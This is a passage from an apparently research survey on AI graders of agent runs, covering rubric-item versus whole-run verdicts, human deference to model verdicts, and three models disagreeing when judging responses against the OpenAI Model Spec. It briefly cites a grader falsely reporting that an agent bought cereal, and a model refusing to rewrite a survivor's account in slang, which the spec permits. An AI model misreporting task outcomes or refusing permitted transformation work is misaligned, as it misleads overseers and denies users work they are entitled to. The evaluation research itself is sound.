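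The closest test of task-specific detail is by Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*. Their tasks send an agent to several websites, and each has about six rubric items, such as reporting the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse. On 120 runs that people had graded, they compared a single verdict from a WebJudge-style grader with separate verdicts on each item:

| Method | Kappa with people | Successes failed |
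|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole run | 0.51 | 30% |
| A run passes only if every item passes | 0.85 | 3% |

The difference is large, but people had also graded the runs item by item. The item-by-item method therefore gave the model the same definition of success as the human graders, while WebJudge had the model work out its own. WebJudge also uses only selected screenshots, while the item-by-item grader uses all of them. A fairer test would have a second group of people grade whole runs without the items.

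Item-by-item grading has since spread to *MyPCBench* (2026), which also uses every screenshot. Dividing up the recording seems less useful than dividing up the rubric. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested judging each screenshot separately, which made the grader more lenient but no better at telling successes from failures. Its grader for whole runs agreed with people on 89 per cent of 128 runs (kappa 0.77).

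People can also agree well with each other when they use detailed rubrics. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students applied rubric items to runs by three agents, and their kappa on whether a run fully succeeded was between 0.77 and 0.88. The study did not test a shorter rubric.

An explicit item may also help a grader catch something it would otherwise miss. In an example from Lù and colleagues, the user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the grader wrongly stated that the agent had bought it. An item requiring an order confirmation might have prevented this mistake.

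But whoever writes that item must decide whether agents should spend money at all. Rosset and colleagues have a similar task about buying face wash, and their rubric requires the agent to stop just before paying unless the user has given permission. An agent that stops at the checkout would pass this rubric but fail the cereal one.

The Universal Verifier's prompts reached about 1,800 lines, and at that length the model did not always apply the rules in them. Requiring the model to check certain rules by name before giving a verdict partly solved this.

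Finer categories lowered agreement about agents' runs too. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled 523 passages from such runs. Their kappa was 0.76 for broad types of action, but they agreed on both the type and the subtype for only 63 per cent of the passages.

### Human grades before and after seeing the model's

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the 106 runs, kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and people, and 0.57 between two people. But the people whose grades were used for the 0.58 had already seen the verifier's verdict and reasons.

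| | Before seeing the model's verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model-human kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Human-passed runs that the model failed | 62% | 35% |
| Human-human raw agreement | 80% | 83% |
| Human-human kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |

(The 0.63 comes from the same kind of labels as the 0.58, which is an average over three runs of the model.)

Only the first column measures reproducibility, and there the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. After seeing the model's verdicts, people changed 34 of their own, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were probably corrections. One grader had assumed that several UPS shops offered the usual services, then noticed that no screenshot showed those services. In other cases, graders may have deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues could have measured this deference by showing some graders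 a deliberately wrong verdict.

The researchers tried 32 versions of the grader on the 140 runs while developing it. The kappa of 0.64 comes from the same runs, so it may overstate how well the grader would do on new ones.

### Three models applying one specification

It is easier to see how models interpret the rules when they grade text, because there are no screenshots to select. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the complete OpenAI Model Spec, a long public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it.

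Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 68 per cent of the responses, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 72 per cent, and o3 and Gemini on 77 per cent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude flagged 48 per cent of the responses as problematic, compared with 36 per cent for o3 and 37 per cent for Gemini.

Claude was not simply stricter, however. If the agreement figures refer to whether a grader flagged a response, then Claude flagged about 23 per cent of the responses that o3 did not flag, as a share of all 5,000, and o3 flagged about 10 per cent that Claude did not. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the specification. They print three examples:

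| Response | Reason to accept it | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| A homeschool science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, as the user asked | o3: it contains no false statements. | Claude: leaving out established theories breaks the rule on factual accuracy. |
| A simplified example of how banks assess loans | Claude: it is educational. | o3: it is financial advice and needs a disclaimer. |
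| A refusal to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang | Gemini: a "conscientious employee" may push back against a request that harms the user's interests. | Claude: the specification allows the model to transform text that the user provides. |

The first two disputes need a ruling on a specific case, such as whether an omission can make a response inaccurate. In the third, two passages of the specification conflict, so its writers would have to decide which takes priority.

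Zhang and colleagues propose using such disagreements to find unclear passages in the specification, much as the political science study used them to find ambiguous texts, but they did not revise the specification and test it again. They wrote their scenarios to bring values into conflict, so the graders would probably agree more often on everyday requests. No people graded the 5,000 responses, so it is unknown whether human graders would have agreed more often.
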